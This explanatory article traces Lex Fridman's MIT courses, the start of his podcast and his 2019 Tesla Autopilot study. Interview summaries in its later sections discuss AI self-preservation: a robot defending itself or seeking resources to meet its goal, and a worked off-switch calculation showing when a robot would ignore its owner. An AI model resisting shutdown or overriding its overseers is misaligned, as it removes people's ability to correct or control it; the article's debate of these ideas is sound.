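# How Lex Fridman's MIT courses became the Lex Fridman Podcast

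## The MIT courses on self-driving cars and artificial general intelligence, 2017 to early 2018

The Lex Fridman Podcast is a series of long interviews, at first mostly with artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and later also with politicians, athletes and artists. Lex Fridman, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started it in 2018 as the Artificial Intelligence Podcast and gave it its present name in August 2020. The first episodes came from a short course he ran at MIT in January 2018 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI able to do most or all of the intellectual tasks that people can do. He had started an earlier course, on self-driving cars, in 2017.

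Fridman earned a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at Drexel University in 2014, with a thesis on identifying computer users by their behaviour. In 2015 he joined MIT's AgeLab as a research scientist, a post outside the teaching faculty. There he studied how people drive and worked with Toyota on learning algorithms for semi-autonomous cars, which still need a person at the wheel.

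Both courses ran in January, which MIT sets aside for short classes between its autumn and spring terms. MIT students could register for credit, but outsiders could also follow the courses. The AGI course's web page, which survives as a copy in Tencent Cloud's *2018MIT课程:通用人工智能* (2018), included the line "Listeners are welcome". Fridman also put the recordings online. According to JetsonHacks' *Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2018), he wanted the driving course to be free and open to everyone, and planned to release its 20 lectures and guest talks one every other day.

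### Deep learning for self-driving cars

The driving course, 6.S094, assumed no background in machine learning. It taught deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers to find useful patterns in raw data. Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights and adds a constant. It then applies a non-linear function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. During training, the network makes a prediction and a loss function measures the error. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how much each weight contributed to that error and in which direction to change it.

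In *MIT 6.S094* (2018), the first lecture of that year's course, Fridman explained why the layers matter. One slide showed triangles and circles that no straight line could separate when they were plotted by horizontal and vertical position. A straight line could separate them on a plot of angle against distance from the centre. A deep network learns such changes of representation from examples, so nobody has to think of them in advance.

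The five lectures of 2017 covered the basics, reinforcement learning, networks that steer from camera images, networks with a memory for sequences, and systems that share control with a driver. Guests that year included Chris Gerdes of Stanford, on policy and vehicle safety, and Sertac Karaman of MIT, on planning a vehicle's path. In 2018 Fridman added a survey of the self-driving industry, and more of the guests came from companies. The selection of recordings in MIT's *Lectures on Deep Learning, Robotics, and AI* includes talks by Sacha Arnoud, director of engineering at Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless cars; Emilio Frazzoli, chief technology officer of the start-up nuTonomy; and Sterling Anderson, who had led Tesla's Autopilot team before co-founding Aurora. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers and controls speed, but the driver must stay attentive.

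Fridman did not expect these companies to remove the driver soon. He told the class that perfect perception and control around people could be "two, three, four decades away", and that full autonomy would almost require human-level intelligence. He thought avoiding obstacles at 30 miles an hour was the easy part. Rare situations and human behavior were harder to handle, such as a driver who is late for work and wants to overtake in the opposing lane. His group had put its own neural network in a Tesla alongside Autopilot. Both systems used a single camera, and when their outputs differed, the driver was flagged to step in. Fridman concluded that a car should monitor its driver as closely as the road. The same interest also motivated his 2019 study of Tesla drivers.

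### DeepTraffic

The main project of 6.S094 was DeepTraffic, a competition in which participants trained a neural network to drive one car through heavy traffic on a simulated seven-lane motorway. The simulation ran in a web browser, so participants needed no special hardware. They trained the network with deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward.

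*DeepTraffic* (Fridman, Jenik and Terwilliger, 2018) describes a simulated road with 20 cars and a speed limit of 80 miles an hour. The program divides the road into a grid. An occupied cell holds its car's speed, and an empty cell holds a higher maximum value, so high numbers mark places where a car could go fast. The network receives a slice of this grid, and the entrant decides how far the slice reaches ahead, behind and to the sides. The network then picks one of five actions: change lane to the left, change lane to the right, speed up, slow down, or carry on as before. The other 19 cars act at random, within limits that make them look roughly realistic. A separate "safety system" blocks any move that would cause a crash.

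The reward depends on speed alone. According to a programmer's answer that kandi's *deeptraffic* reproduces, it is average speed rescaled to run from −3 to 3. Since the reward for a good lane change may come only many moves later, the network has to estimate long-run value. It learns a function Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after action a in situation s. Following each move, training pulls that estimate towards

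r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum runs over the five actions available next. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten moves away keeps about 35 per cent of its value, and at γ = 0.99 it keeps about 90 per cent.

Entrants chose the size of the network, the slice of road, γ and other settings instead of writing driving rules. They then pressed a button to train the network and submitted the result. A server ran each entry ten times, or many more if it was near the top, and took the median of its average speeds. In 2018, MIT students had to reach 65 miles an hour for credit. Fridman and colleagues counted 7,120 students and 13,417 submissions in the first round of the competition, and 96.6 years of simulated driving. In his January 2018 lecture, Fridman said there had been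 more than 18,000 submissions the year before. Their paper plots only the first 90 days, so the larger figure may include later entries.

The submissions also tested which settings work. Larger networks generally drove faster but took longer to train. A long view of the road ahead helped a good deal, while a view of more than about five cells behind added little. Giving the network a memory of past moments did not help at all, which surprised the researchers. Raising γ nearly always helped, because to keep moving, a car has to steer clear of clusters of slow traffic well before it reaches them. Early on, many entrants insisted that no car could average more than 73 miles an hour. When someone beat 73, the supposed limit moved to 74, and it kept rising until the leading score reached 76.29.

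Fridman and colleagues also found that the faster the trained car went, the faster the rest of the traffic flowed, starting from 51.7 miles an hour. They made this claim only for roads where a single car plans its moves. For 2018 they let entrants control up to ten cars with one network and added two more contests: SegFuse, on labelling every pixel of driving video, and DeepCrash, in which small cars learned to avoid collisions at 30 miles an hour in an MIT gym.

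### The "black box" of AGI

The AGI course, 6.S099, opened on 22 January 2018, the Monday after the DeepTraffic deadline. In the opening lecture, *MIT AGI* (2018), Fridman described the kind of discussion he wanted. Public debate about AGI focused on whether robots would kill everyone or machines would free people from unpleasant work, a focus he called "very important but over-represented". People in that debate treated AGI as a black box, ignoring how it might work and asking only what would happen to society once somebody had built it.

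Fridman objected that the underlying disagreement in this debate was about how hard AGI is to build, and that nobody can judge the difficulty without looking at the methods. He called questions of safety and ethics "fundamental, extremely important", but thought it unconstructive to discuss them without also examining how the systems work. To illustrate how people misunderstand the methods, he used a joke from Twitter in which a Google intern writes a few lines of code that try out settings for a neural network one after another, and the press reports that Google's AI has created its own baby AI.

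Fridman believed that researchers were "very far away" from human-level intelligence and would not get there "without a major leap and breakthrough and paradigm shift". Most successes of deep learning still depended on huge sets of hand-labelled examples. Networks were poor at applying what they had learned in one domain to another, and once trained they could not efficiently keep learning. He also noted that ResNet-152, a leading image-recognition network of the time, had about 60 million connections, compared with roughly a thousand trillion in the human brain. But he added that "far" might not mean a long time, since a few breakthroughs, or even one, could change everything. He compared AI researchers to people feeling for a light switch in a dark room of unknown size.

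In the same lecture, Fridman warned that engineers who know how simple the code is can easily dismiss the larger questions. He cited the making of nuclear weapons during the Second World War as an example of where that leads, and said the excuse "I'm just a scientist" was "a flawed way of thinking". Engineers, he said, had to consider the broad effects of their work and prevent the harms they could already foresee. He also urged caution because people had adopted new technologies faster in every decade of the past century, so a new idea might have widespread effects almost overnight.

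This is hard to reconcile with the advice to study methods first. If one idea could change everything and spread at once, work on the consequences cannot wait until the methods are clear. Fridman proposed doing both together, and one argument for this is that safety proposals are hard to test if they ignore how a system learns. In practice, the programme focused heavily on methods. He had told the driving class that the AGI course would look extensively at reward functions that produce behaviour nobody intended, but only one guest talk in MIT's selection had a title about safety or policy, and it was about weapons.

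### The speakers

Fridman described an intelligent machine as a stack of tasks: taking in raw sensor data, forming representations of it, reasoning with those representations and acting in the world. He asked all the guests how much of that stack a machine can learn.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, represented the learning-based approach to AI. He spoke about self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself, and meta-learning, in which training on many tasks helps a system learn new ones faster. Fridman's favourite example of self-play was AlphaGo Zero, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go in 2017 without studying human games.

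Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, took children as his starting point, since they often need only one example to learn a concept and intuitively grasp how objects move. According to *MIT AGI*, a page by MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, his main point was that knowledge of how the mind solves such problems can help engineers build machines that form models of the world and use them to explain, imagine and plan. The related papers on that page include a study in which ten-month-old infants inferred how much someone valued a goal from the effort spent on reaching it. Nate Derbinsky of Northeastern University presented cognitive architectures, which are attempts to model all of cognition in one systematic design.

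Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the software Mathematica, came from a different tradition. His question-answering service Wolfram Alpha draws on a large store of explicitly organised knowledge, and Fridman wondered whether representations learned by a neural network could be added to such a store and used for reasoning. Wolfram had also studied cellular automata, grids of cells that switch on and off by simple local rules and can produce complex patterns. Fridman thought they resembled neural networks, in which simple units also produce complex behaviour.

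The robotics pioneer Marc Raibert, head of Boston Dynamics, talked about walking machines. As far as Fridman knew, the company's robots used almost no machine learning, and only for perception. Raibert had asked for the dimensions of the lecture room because he planned to bring robots. He also showed videos, and he and Fridman asked the audience not to release some of them, according to the description in Lifeboat Foundation's *Boston Dynamics (Marc Raibert, CEO)*.

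Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern who asked to have a conversation instead of giving a talk, argues that the brain constructs emotions and that emotions have no fixed expressions. Fridman concluded that if people learn from their society how to express an emotion, a machine might learn it too.

Two guests discussed how AI might affect the world. One was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist at Google who had long argued that information technology improves exponentially. Fridman presented him as the counterweight to the engineers' pessimism about AGI. According to Summify's *Ray Kurzweil*, a machine-generated summary of the talk, Kurzweil described the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, as a hierarchy of modules that learn patterns.

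Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British non-profit that works against weapons it considers unacceptable, spoke about "meaningful human control" over weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. He and Heather Roff had earlier set out the idea in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), which begins from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer gives the signal, without understanding the situation, does not really exercise control. The second premise matters more in practice because it rules out adding a human operator to an otherwise automatic weapon as an easy remedy.

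The recordings include no talk by Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, who had written the JavaScript library that DeepTraffic ran on. The schedule that Tencent Cloud copied listed him as speaking on deep learning at 1 pm on 29 January, and Fridman still announced him in the opening lecture a week earlier. MIT's page lists no talk by him, but it is only a selection, so it is unclear whether he spoke.

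### DreamVision, ANGEL and EthicalCar

Students who wanted credit had to enter one of three competitions. They also had to submit five links to VoteAI, a site where participants rated articles for and against AGI, and vote on ten others.

DreamVision extended DeepDream, a Google technique that alters a picture to exaggerate the patterns a neural network detects in it. Students applied the technique to video and blended several streams. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, were to choose the most beautiful result.

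ANGEL (Artificial Neural Generator of Emotion and Language) was a variation on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a written conversation. ANGEL used facial expressions instead of words. Students trained a network to move the 26 muscles of an animated face, and each face had ten seconds to impress a viewer, who then chose between two of them. Fridman and his teaching assistants also planned to enter, with their own expressions mapped onto the same kind of face. Fridman said nobody knew whether the system could make a viewer feel anything.

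EthicalCar was a version of DeepTraffic with pedestrians who moved unpredictably. DeepTraffic's safety system had prevented any harm, and speed was the only aim. Students now had to include human life in the loss function and decide how much weight to give it against speed.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the penalty for a route is its travel time in seconds plus a weight w times the chance of hitting a pedestrian. Route A takes 100 seconds with a chance of 0.001, and route B takes 110 seconds with a chance of 0.0001.

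Cost of A = 100 + 0.001w

Cost of B = 110 + 0.0001w

With w = 5,000, the total is 105 for A and 110.5 for B, so the program takes A, the faster and more dangerous route. With w = 20,000, the totals are 120 and 112, so it takes B, the safer one. The totals are equal when 0.0009w = 10, which makes w about 11,100 seconds. Anyone who thinks hitting a pedestrian is worse than a delay of roughly three hours should therefore want route B.

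Both routes lie on a Pareto front, the set of options that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another. A third route that took 115 seconds with a chance of 0.001 would not belong there, since A is faster and no more dangerous. Training can discard routes like that one, but somebody has to set w before it can choose between A and B.

Fridman told the class that this was "an engineering question" and not an ethical one, noting that the US government and insurance companies already put a price on human life. Finding good routes is an engineering question, but choosing w is a moral judgement, whoever makes it. Fridman came close to admitting this elsewhere in *MIT AGI*, where he said that people define loss functions, which are "therefore deeply flawed" once a system leaves the laboratory.

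He planned to continue the course beyond its first two weeks and into the spring, with new projects, more speakers on subjects such as bias and neuroscience, and what he called "conversations on video".

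## From course conversations to the Artificial Intelligence Podcast, 2018

The move from lectures to interviews began when a guest, Lisa Feldman Barrett, asked for a conversation instead of a talk. In *MIT AGI*, Fridman told the students to expect something "a little bit challenging and fun". He released the recording on 24 February 2018, amid a run of course lectures, according to Summify's *Lex Fridman*, a list of the videos on his YouTube channel. The filmed conversations he had promised for the spring followed, with two people who had not been on the list of speakers.

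### The first two interviews

The first conversation was with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, and had written *Life 3.0*, a book about the future of AI. It went on YouTube on 19 April 2018, between course lectures by Nate Derbinsky and Ilya Sutskever. At the start of the video, Fridman introduced the conversation as part of 6.S099 and sent viewers to the course website for "other lectures or conversations like this one". He did not mention a podcast. The video's current title, which numbers it as the first episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, must have been added later, since the show took that name only in 2020.

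Music and talk from local radio stations leaked into the recording and, Fridman said, almost completely ruined it. He learned to use two audio-editing programs to repair what he could. He evidently had no studio or sound crew. "I'm not an audio engineer. Neither is anybody else in our group", he told viewers, and thanked them for their patience.

Some of the questions came from social media and others from the course. Fridman told Tegmark about Stephen Wolfram's idea that simple systems such as cellular automata might already contain something like AGI, which people miss because they cannot communicate with it. Tegmark disagreed. He said that a computer needs an enormous amount of calculation to predict how the water in a bottle will move over the next five seconds, while the water simply moves, but that the bottle still cannot write a book or give an interview.

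Tegmark also explained why networks need many layers, a question the driving course had approached with triangles and circles. To multiply 1,000 numbers together, he said, a network with a single hidden layer needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ neurons, more than there are atoms in the universe. A deep network needs only about 4,000, because four neurons can multiply two numbers, the next layer can multiply the results in pairs, and so on. Multiplying 1,000 numbers this way takes 999 multiplications, for a total of 3,996 neurons.

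In an interview, the guest could also question the host. When Tegmark asked whether a household robot should really have feelings, Fridman replied that he would want it at least to appear conscious, and doubted that anyone could tell the difference. Tegmark then asked him to imagine doctors paralysing a patient, operating while the patient feels excruciating pain, and afterwards giving a drug that erases the memory. The patient would behave the same as under an ordinary anaesthetic. Fridman conceded that, at least in that case, experience itself matters.

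The second interview, with Christof Koch, was mainly about consciousness. Koch was a neuroscientist who headed the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle. The interview appeared on YouTube on 29 May. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Christof Koch*, Fridman again presented the conversation as part of 6.S099 and asked viewers to suggest guests for the course. He opened with a question he had also asked Tegmark, whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the universe. Tegmark had guessed that no one else in the observable universe had built telescopes, but Koch thought intelligent life elsewhere was overwhelmingly likely.

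Koch mainly argued that intelligence concerns what a system can do, while consciousness concerns what it is like to be that system. He gave examples of people who are conscious without acting intelligently. Some patients in a vegetative state show no purposeful behaviour, yet brain recordings indicate that they have experiences. Dreamers have vivid experiences while their bodies are paralysed. Koch himself had floated in a dark, soundproof tank until he stopped planning, remembering or thinking, but he had remained fully conscious.

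Fridman asked how anyone could test a machine for consciousness. Koch described a test for people called "zap and zip", which sends a magnetic pulse into the brain and measures how complex the electrical response is. He said it had been right every time in cases where doctors already knew whether the person was conscious. The pulse would probably break a computer, and asking the machine would not settle the question, since a future voice assistant would say it was conscious whether or not it was. Koch therefore thought that judging whether a machine was conscious required a theory of consciousness. He favoured integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system works as a single whole.

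### The audio feed and the two starting dates

Podcast apps did not carry either interview until the end of the summer. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of Lex Fridman Podcast* dates the Tegmark episode to 26 August 2018 and the Koch episode to 2 September, about four and three months after their respective videos. Sources that rely on the audio feed will therefore date the podcast's start to August 2018, while those that rely on YouTube will date it to April. The episode order doesn't settle the date, because Tegmark comes first in both places and is also number 1 in *Lexicap*, Karpathy's collection of machine-made transcripts of the show. April is the better date for the first interview, and August is the better date for when people could first subscribe to the podcast in an app.

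Fridman still described both conversations in the feed as part of the MIT course on AGI. The feed also carried at least one of the course's lectures. Fridman described it in *Ilya Sutskever* as an excerpt from Sutskever's talk, with the questions that followed. The entry is missing from My Podcast Data's list, so Fridman probably removed it later, leaving only interviews in the series.

The third episode, with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, came out on 17 October. Audio and video now appeared on the same day, and the written description no longer mentioned the course. But in December, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Stuart Russell*, Fridman still introduced the conversation as part of both the MIT course on AGI and the Artificial Intelligence Podcast. *Stuart Russell Featured in MIT Interview* (2018), from Russell's research group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, did not mention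 a podcast. For most of the year, then, the same recording could pass as course material or as a podcast episode, under MIT's name.

### The guests of late 2018

Fridman released ten more interviews between mid-October and the end of December, five of them in December. The twelve episodes of 2018 average about an hour and range from 33 minutes, with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, to 87 minutes, with Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python.

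Most of the guests had helped invent the methods taught in the courses. Fridman considered Yoshua Bengio one of the three researchers most responsible for the advance of deep learning. Juergen Schmidhuber had co-created long short-term memory networks, which can retain information over a sequence. Fridman's students had used one to animate the faces in ANGEL. Pieter Abbeel of the University of California, Berkeley, taught robots through imitation and deep reinforcement learning, the technique behind DeepTraffic.

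Vladimir Vapnik represented an older, more mathematical tradition. He had co-invented support vector machines, which separate two classes of data by the widest possible gap, and helped develop a theory of when a program that has learned from examples will succeed on new ones. Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University had co-created Libratus, the first program to beat top players at two-player, no-limit Texas hold'em poker, a game in which players act without seeing each other's cards.

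Van Rossum and Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, were not AI researchers. Their episodes came out a week apart in November, so the podcast had begun to move beyond AI within three months of appearing on podcast apps.

### Why a machine might protect itself

Fridman had thought AI risk was "over-represented" in public debate, but it took up a good part of three of these interviews. He raised it indirectly with Tegmark by asking whether an AGI would need a body. He suggested that one reason to think so was that a self needs something to preserve.

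Tegmark replied that people want to survive because evolution removed those who did not. He said engineers can design a far wider range of minds than evolution could produce, and an AGI need not fear death. A mind that backed itself up every five minutes would lose only a few minutes of experience in a plane crash. But he thought some people went too far in concluding that there was nothing to worry about. He credited the counterargument to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, among others.

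His example was a robot sent to buy food and cook an Italian dinner. On the way, someone mugs it and tries to break it. The robot doesn't fear death, but it can't make dinner if it's broken, so it has a reason to defend itself or run away even if nobody programmed it to. The same reasoning applies to almost any open-ended goal. Since money, energy and computing power help with most goals, a more ambitious machine would also have a reason to acquire them without being programmed to.

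Fridman kept pressing the question of mortality. He saw the fear of death as a valuable motivator and asked whether intelligence or consciousness required it. Tegmark defined intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, and pointed out that the game-playing program AlphaZero was quite intelligent but had no concept of being turned off. The example also limits Tegmark's own argument, because AlphaZero has a goal but its calculations cover only the board, not the machine it runs on. A system has reason to protect itself only if it includes itself in its planning and can foresee how it might be stopped.

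Pinker agreed with the first half of Tegmark's case. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Steven Pinker*, he said that people confuse intelligence with a will to power because evolution bundled the two together in humans. He argued that a machine's goals "will be whatever we set its goals as", and that giving it the goal of maximising its own power would be "self evidently idiotic". He left out the possibility that a machine might seek power as a means to something harmless, as in the example of the cooking robot, whose only goal is to make dinner. Fridman had heard that example months earlier but did not put it to Pinker.

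### Whether engineers would prevent it

Pinker called a second group of fears "utterly fanciful", such as a machine that is told to make paper clips and turns people into paper clips, or one that is asked for world peace and kills everyone. He thought these scenarios were self-defeating because they assume that engineers are brilliant enough to build a machine that can cure cancer but too stupid to tell it not to kill the patients, and that the machine cannot work out what they meant. He argued that real engineering balances many aims, as in cars, which have brakes even though their purpose is to go fast.

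Fridman welcomed this view as "refreshingly rational". He said that, as someone who worked on autonomous cars, he found it a little offensive to hear that engineers would forget about safety. He said he often lay awake thinking about the 40,000 people who die on American roads each year. Still, he put other people's opposing arguments to Pinker. Pinker had once remarked that if Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, were serious about the danger, he would stop building self-driving cars. Musk had answered that a car is narrow AI, built for one task, whereas general AI would have a million times more computing power and an open-ended goal. Pinker thought the distinction irrelevant, because a truly general intelligence would be even better at weighing several aims at once.

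Tegmark had already said that a safe AGI must understand people's goals, adopt them and retain them. Pinker's argument addresses only the first requirement. A machine could understand exactly what its makers meant and still act on what they wrote, unless they had also built it to follow their intent. DeepTraffic had shown this on a small scale, since its network was rewarded only for speed and needed a separate system to prevent crashes.

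Their evidence on engineering also conflicts. Pinker cited records showing that deaths from plane crashes, car crashes and workplace accidents had all fallen steeply, and he credited a culture that tests systems before trusting them. Tegmark cited the Germanwings pilot Andreas Lubitz, who killed more than 100 people by setting the autopilot to descend into the Alps. The computer carried out the command even though it had maps of the terrain. Flying did become much safer, and the autopilot did lack an obvious safeguard. But engineers made flying safer partly by studying crashes, and they could not learn in the same way from an accident that ended civilisation.

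Fridman also raised the writer Sam Harris's argument that AI will obviously become a threat to human existence at some point, and that people should worry now because nobody knows when. Pinker asked what exactly the threat was, without really addressing the timing, and said that engineers would not connect an untested system to a power plant. He said he would worry if engineers' culture changed radically, and he accepted that laws might be needed to restrain irresponsible engineers. But he said people have a limited "worry budget", which he wanted them to spend on pandemics, nuclear war, cyber security and climate change.

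Tegmark and Pinker also disagreed about how fast AI would advance. Tegmark expected the largest change once machines outdid people at AI research, because progress would no longer have to wait for years-long human development cycles. Pinker called sudden self-improvement "magical thinking", since deep learning in 2018 needed hundreds of thousands of examples and there are not hundreds of thousands of problems like curing cancer. Fridman reminded him that things "can change overnight". He had told his own students in January that a single new idea might change everything.

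### Machines that are unsure of the goal

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, took the danger seriously and proposed a different design. Fridman called it an honour to interview him because Russell had co-written the textbook that introduced Fridman to AI. The interview lasted 86 minutes, compared with 38 for Pinker's. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Fridman asked about general intelligence, progress in the field, and current and future risks.

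Russell objected to the standard way of building AI, which is to give a machine a fixed objective to pursue as well as it can. If people leave something out of the objective, a more capable machine does more damage, and it has no reason to listen when they protest. He wanted machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but remain uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine has a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch it off.

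A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a robot has a plan that its owner would value at +10 with a probability of 0.9 and at −50 with a probability of 0.1. The robot does not know which value is correct, but the owner does.

Act without asking: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4

Switch itself off: 0

Let the owner decide: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The robot does best by letting the owner decide, because the owner will stop the plan only when it is bad. If the robot were certain that the plan was worth 10, the robot would gain nothing by asking and would have no reason to keep the off switch within the owner's reach.

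The result depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, letting the owner decide is worth 9 − 14e, which falls below 4 once e passes about 0.36. A robot that expects its owner to be wrong more often than that would do better to ignore the owner. The robot also has less reason to ask as it learns more and becomes less uncertain.

Russell's proposal keeps Pinker's idea that a capable machine should work out what people mean. Pinker expected this to come with intelligence, whereas Russell thought engineers had to change the objective itself. The proposal fits less well with Tegmark's airliner example, because Lubitz was at the controls and a computer that deferred to him would still have flown into the mountain. It would have refused only if it had also taken the passengers' wishes into account or followed a fixed rule.

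Fridman had pressed Tegmark on this question of whose values a machine should follow. He compared the task to writing the United States Constitution, whose goals held up well in some ways and failed miserably in others, and asked whether agreement was feasible. Tegmark did not want "a bunch of dudes in some tech company" to decide, but did not want to wait for complete agreement either. He proposed starting with "kindergarten ethics", rules that nearly everyone accepts. For example, an aircraft's computer should refuse to fly into a mountain and head for the nearest airport instead.

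## The Tesla Autopilot study and the Elon Musk interview, 2019

While hosting the podcast, Fridman was also studying at MIT whether drivers keep paying attention when a car steers itself. By early April 2019, he and other MIT researchers had posted their results online in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, a preprint, or paper not yet reviewed by a journal. They reported that the Tesla drivers they had filmed stayed alert while using Autopilot. Elon Musk quoted the paper on Twitter, and Tesla offered Fridman an interview with Musk, which came out on 12 April as the podcast's eighteenth episode.

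### Cameras in the cars

*MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team made the recordings. The researchers wanted to observe ordinary driving, so none of them rode along and people drove wherever they liked. The team fitted equipment to 29 cars, 23 of them Teslas. Webcams filmed the driver's face, the driver's body and the road ahead, and in some cars another camera filmed the instrument panel. A small computer in the boot started up with the car and stored the video, the car's location and movements, and the messages on its internal network. After 37 months, the project had collected 7.1 billion frames of video from 122 drivers over 511,638 miles, counting Teslas and other cars together.

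Earlier projects of this kind had focused on the seconds around crashes and near-crashes. Fridman and colleagues also wanted to study the long, uneventful stretches of driving. Labelling billions of frames by hand would have cost too much, so they used the neural network methods Fridman taught in 6.S094 to work out where drivers were looking and how they were sitting.

The researchers recruited drivers through flyers, social networks, online forums and word of mouth. Some drove their own cars, fitted with cameras, for more than a year. Others borrowed a car from MIT for about a month, after passing a criminal-record check and a review of their driving history. They also had about an hour and a half of training and at least 30 minutes on a highway with a researcher.

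### What counted as vigilance

The Autopilot paper used only the Tesla recordings. Rei, in *MIT Study* on the technology site Slashdot, put their total distance at 323,384 miles. Autopilot was in control for 34.8 per cent of that distance, or roughly 112,500 miles.

The researchers then examined 18,928 moments when Autopilot disengaged and the driver took over. Reviewers watched each recording for a "tricky situation", meaning a challenge that could in theory have led to a crash. If they found one, they judged whether the driver had anticipated the problem or responded in time. Several reviewers labelled each of these cases until they agreed. They found 8,729 tricky situations, about 46 per cent of the disengagements, and judged the driver "functionally vigilant" in every one.

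The researchers used their own measure, functional vigilance, which combined a driver's ability to notice danger with judgement about when to let the car drive and when to take over. So someone who glanced at a phone on an empty, straight highway but always took the wheel before roadworks could still count as functionally vigilant.

According to Rei, drivers saw the problem coming and switched Autopilot off early in 90.6 per cent of tricky situations, and reacted quickly once it had begun in 4.5 per cent. The other 4.9 per cent fell under "other", and no situation involved a slow response or a missed danger. Rei counted 8,682 tricky situations, slightly fewer than the abstract gives. On either count, only about 390 cases show a driver reacting quickly to a problem that had already begun.

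The researchers suggested two reasons for the result: drivers had learned Autopilot's limits by using it, and it failed often enough to keep them from trusting it too much. A commenter under Rei's summary, who claimed to be one of the drivers, described taking over at the crests of hills because Autopilot handled them poorly. But if frequent failures keep people alert, a better system might make them less careful. The researchers proposed that cars monitor both the driver and the automation, which Fridman had also recommended to his students.

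### Earlier and later research on attention

The result surprised people in the field because decades of research had suggested the opposite. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more after the first half hour. Later researchers found similar lapses in people who supervised automatic systems, including pilots. Drivers have less time than pilots to recover from a lapse. The NASA psychologist Stephen Casner said in Scientific American that they have one second when something appears in front of the car.

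Evidence from the road was less clear. In *80 MPH and out-of-the-loop*, Biondi, Lohani and colleagues (2018) noted signs that handing control to a car might lower drivers' arousal and so their engagement. They measured physiology and behaviour in people driving a Tesla Model S with and without Autopilot. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, published the *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, which covered driver-assistance systems like Autopilot. Its researchers recorded 5 minor crashes and 66 near-crashes, and found no statistical relationship between the rate of these events and whether the systems were on. This fits Fridman's result better than the laboratory work does, but with so few events the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

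The most direct comparison came in 2021, from other MIT researchers who used recordings from the same project after Fridman had stopped leading it. Loveday (2021), in *New Tesla Autopilot Attention Study*, reported that they modelled where drivers looked around the time of 290 Autopilot disengagements. Electrek quoted their main finding that drivers looked away from the road for longer with Autopilot on. The longest and most frequent of these glances went downwards or to the centre of the dashboard and had nothing to do with driving. Of these, 22 per cent lasted more than two seconds, long enough for a car at 60 miles an hour to travel 176 feet.

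Both results can be true, since drivers may look away more often and still take over in time whenever a problem is visible well in advance. The 2021 study had no evidence on crashes, so it doesn't show that the longer glances caused any. But it makes it hard to take "functionally vigilant" to mean that people watched the road as closely as before.

### The criticism

Missy Cummings, a Duke University professor who later advised the US road-safety regulator, called the 2019 study "deeply flawed" and objected to its method and small sample. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip-maker Nvidia, suggested that Fridman should have sent it for peer review before seeking press coverage. The journalist Edward Niedermeyer wrote in *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, an article for The Drive, that Fridman blocked her on Twitter over the suggestion.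 Niedermeyer disclosed that Fridman had blocked him too, after he criticised DeepTraffic.

Niedermeyer objected mainly to the choice of drivers. The project had recruited partly through Tesla forums, where many members admired the company or owned its shares, and they might drive more carefully in a study that could make Autopilot look good. The Slashdot commenter, who had answered a flyer at a Tesla service centre, reported remembering the cameras and paying extra attention only about 1 per cent of the time. One person's recollection cannot settle the matter, and a camera may still influence a driver who has forgotten it.

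Niedermeyer also thought the screening and training had produced unusually careful drivers. This objection is weaker for the Autopilot result because it concerns people who borrowed MIT's cars, while the Tesla drivers mostly or entirely owned theirs. Fridman and colleagues also described training on the assistance systems in Volvos and Cadillacs but did not mention Autopilot.

According to The Drive, the researchers themselves had warned that Tesla owners were unusually comfortable with technology, that the sample lacked high-risk groups such as teenagers, and that problems might appear only after longer use. They also questioned how they had labelled tricky situations and whether functional vigilance translated into safety. Many of the cars were also old. Rei noted that fewer than a quarter had even the second version of Tesla's Autopilot hardware, when the third was already coming out.

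Small numbers of drivers matter more here than the thousands of labelled events suggest. If a driver fails to respond in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that would still produce a perfect record one time in twenty. For n = 8,729, that rate is about one case in 2,900, but the calculation treats the cases as independent, and cases from the same careful person are not. If we count drivers instead, assuming one for each of the project's 23 Teslas, n = 23, and as many as one owner in eight could be dangerously inattentive without any appearing in the sample. This calculation also assumes that the researchers picked owners at random, which they did not.

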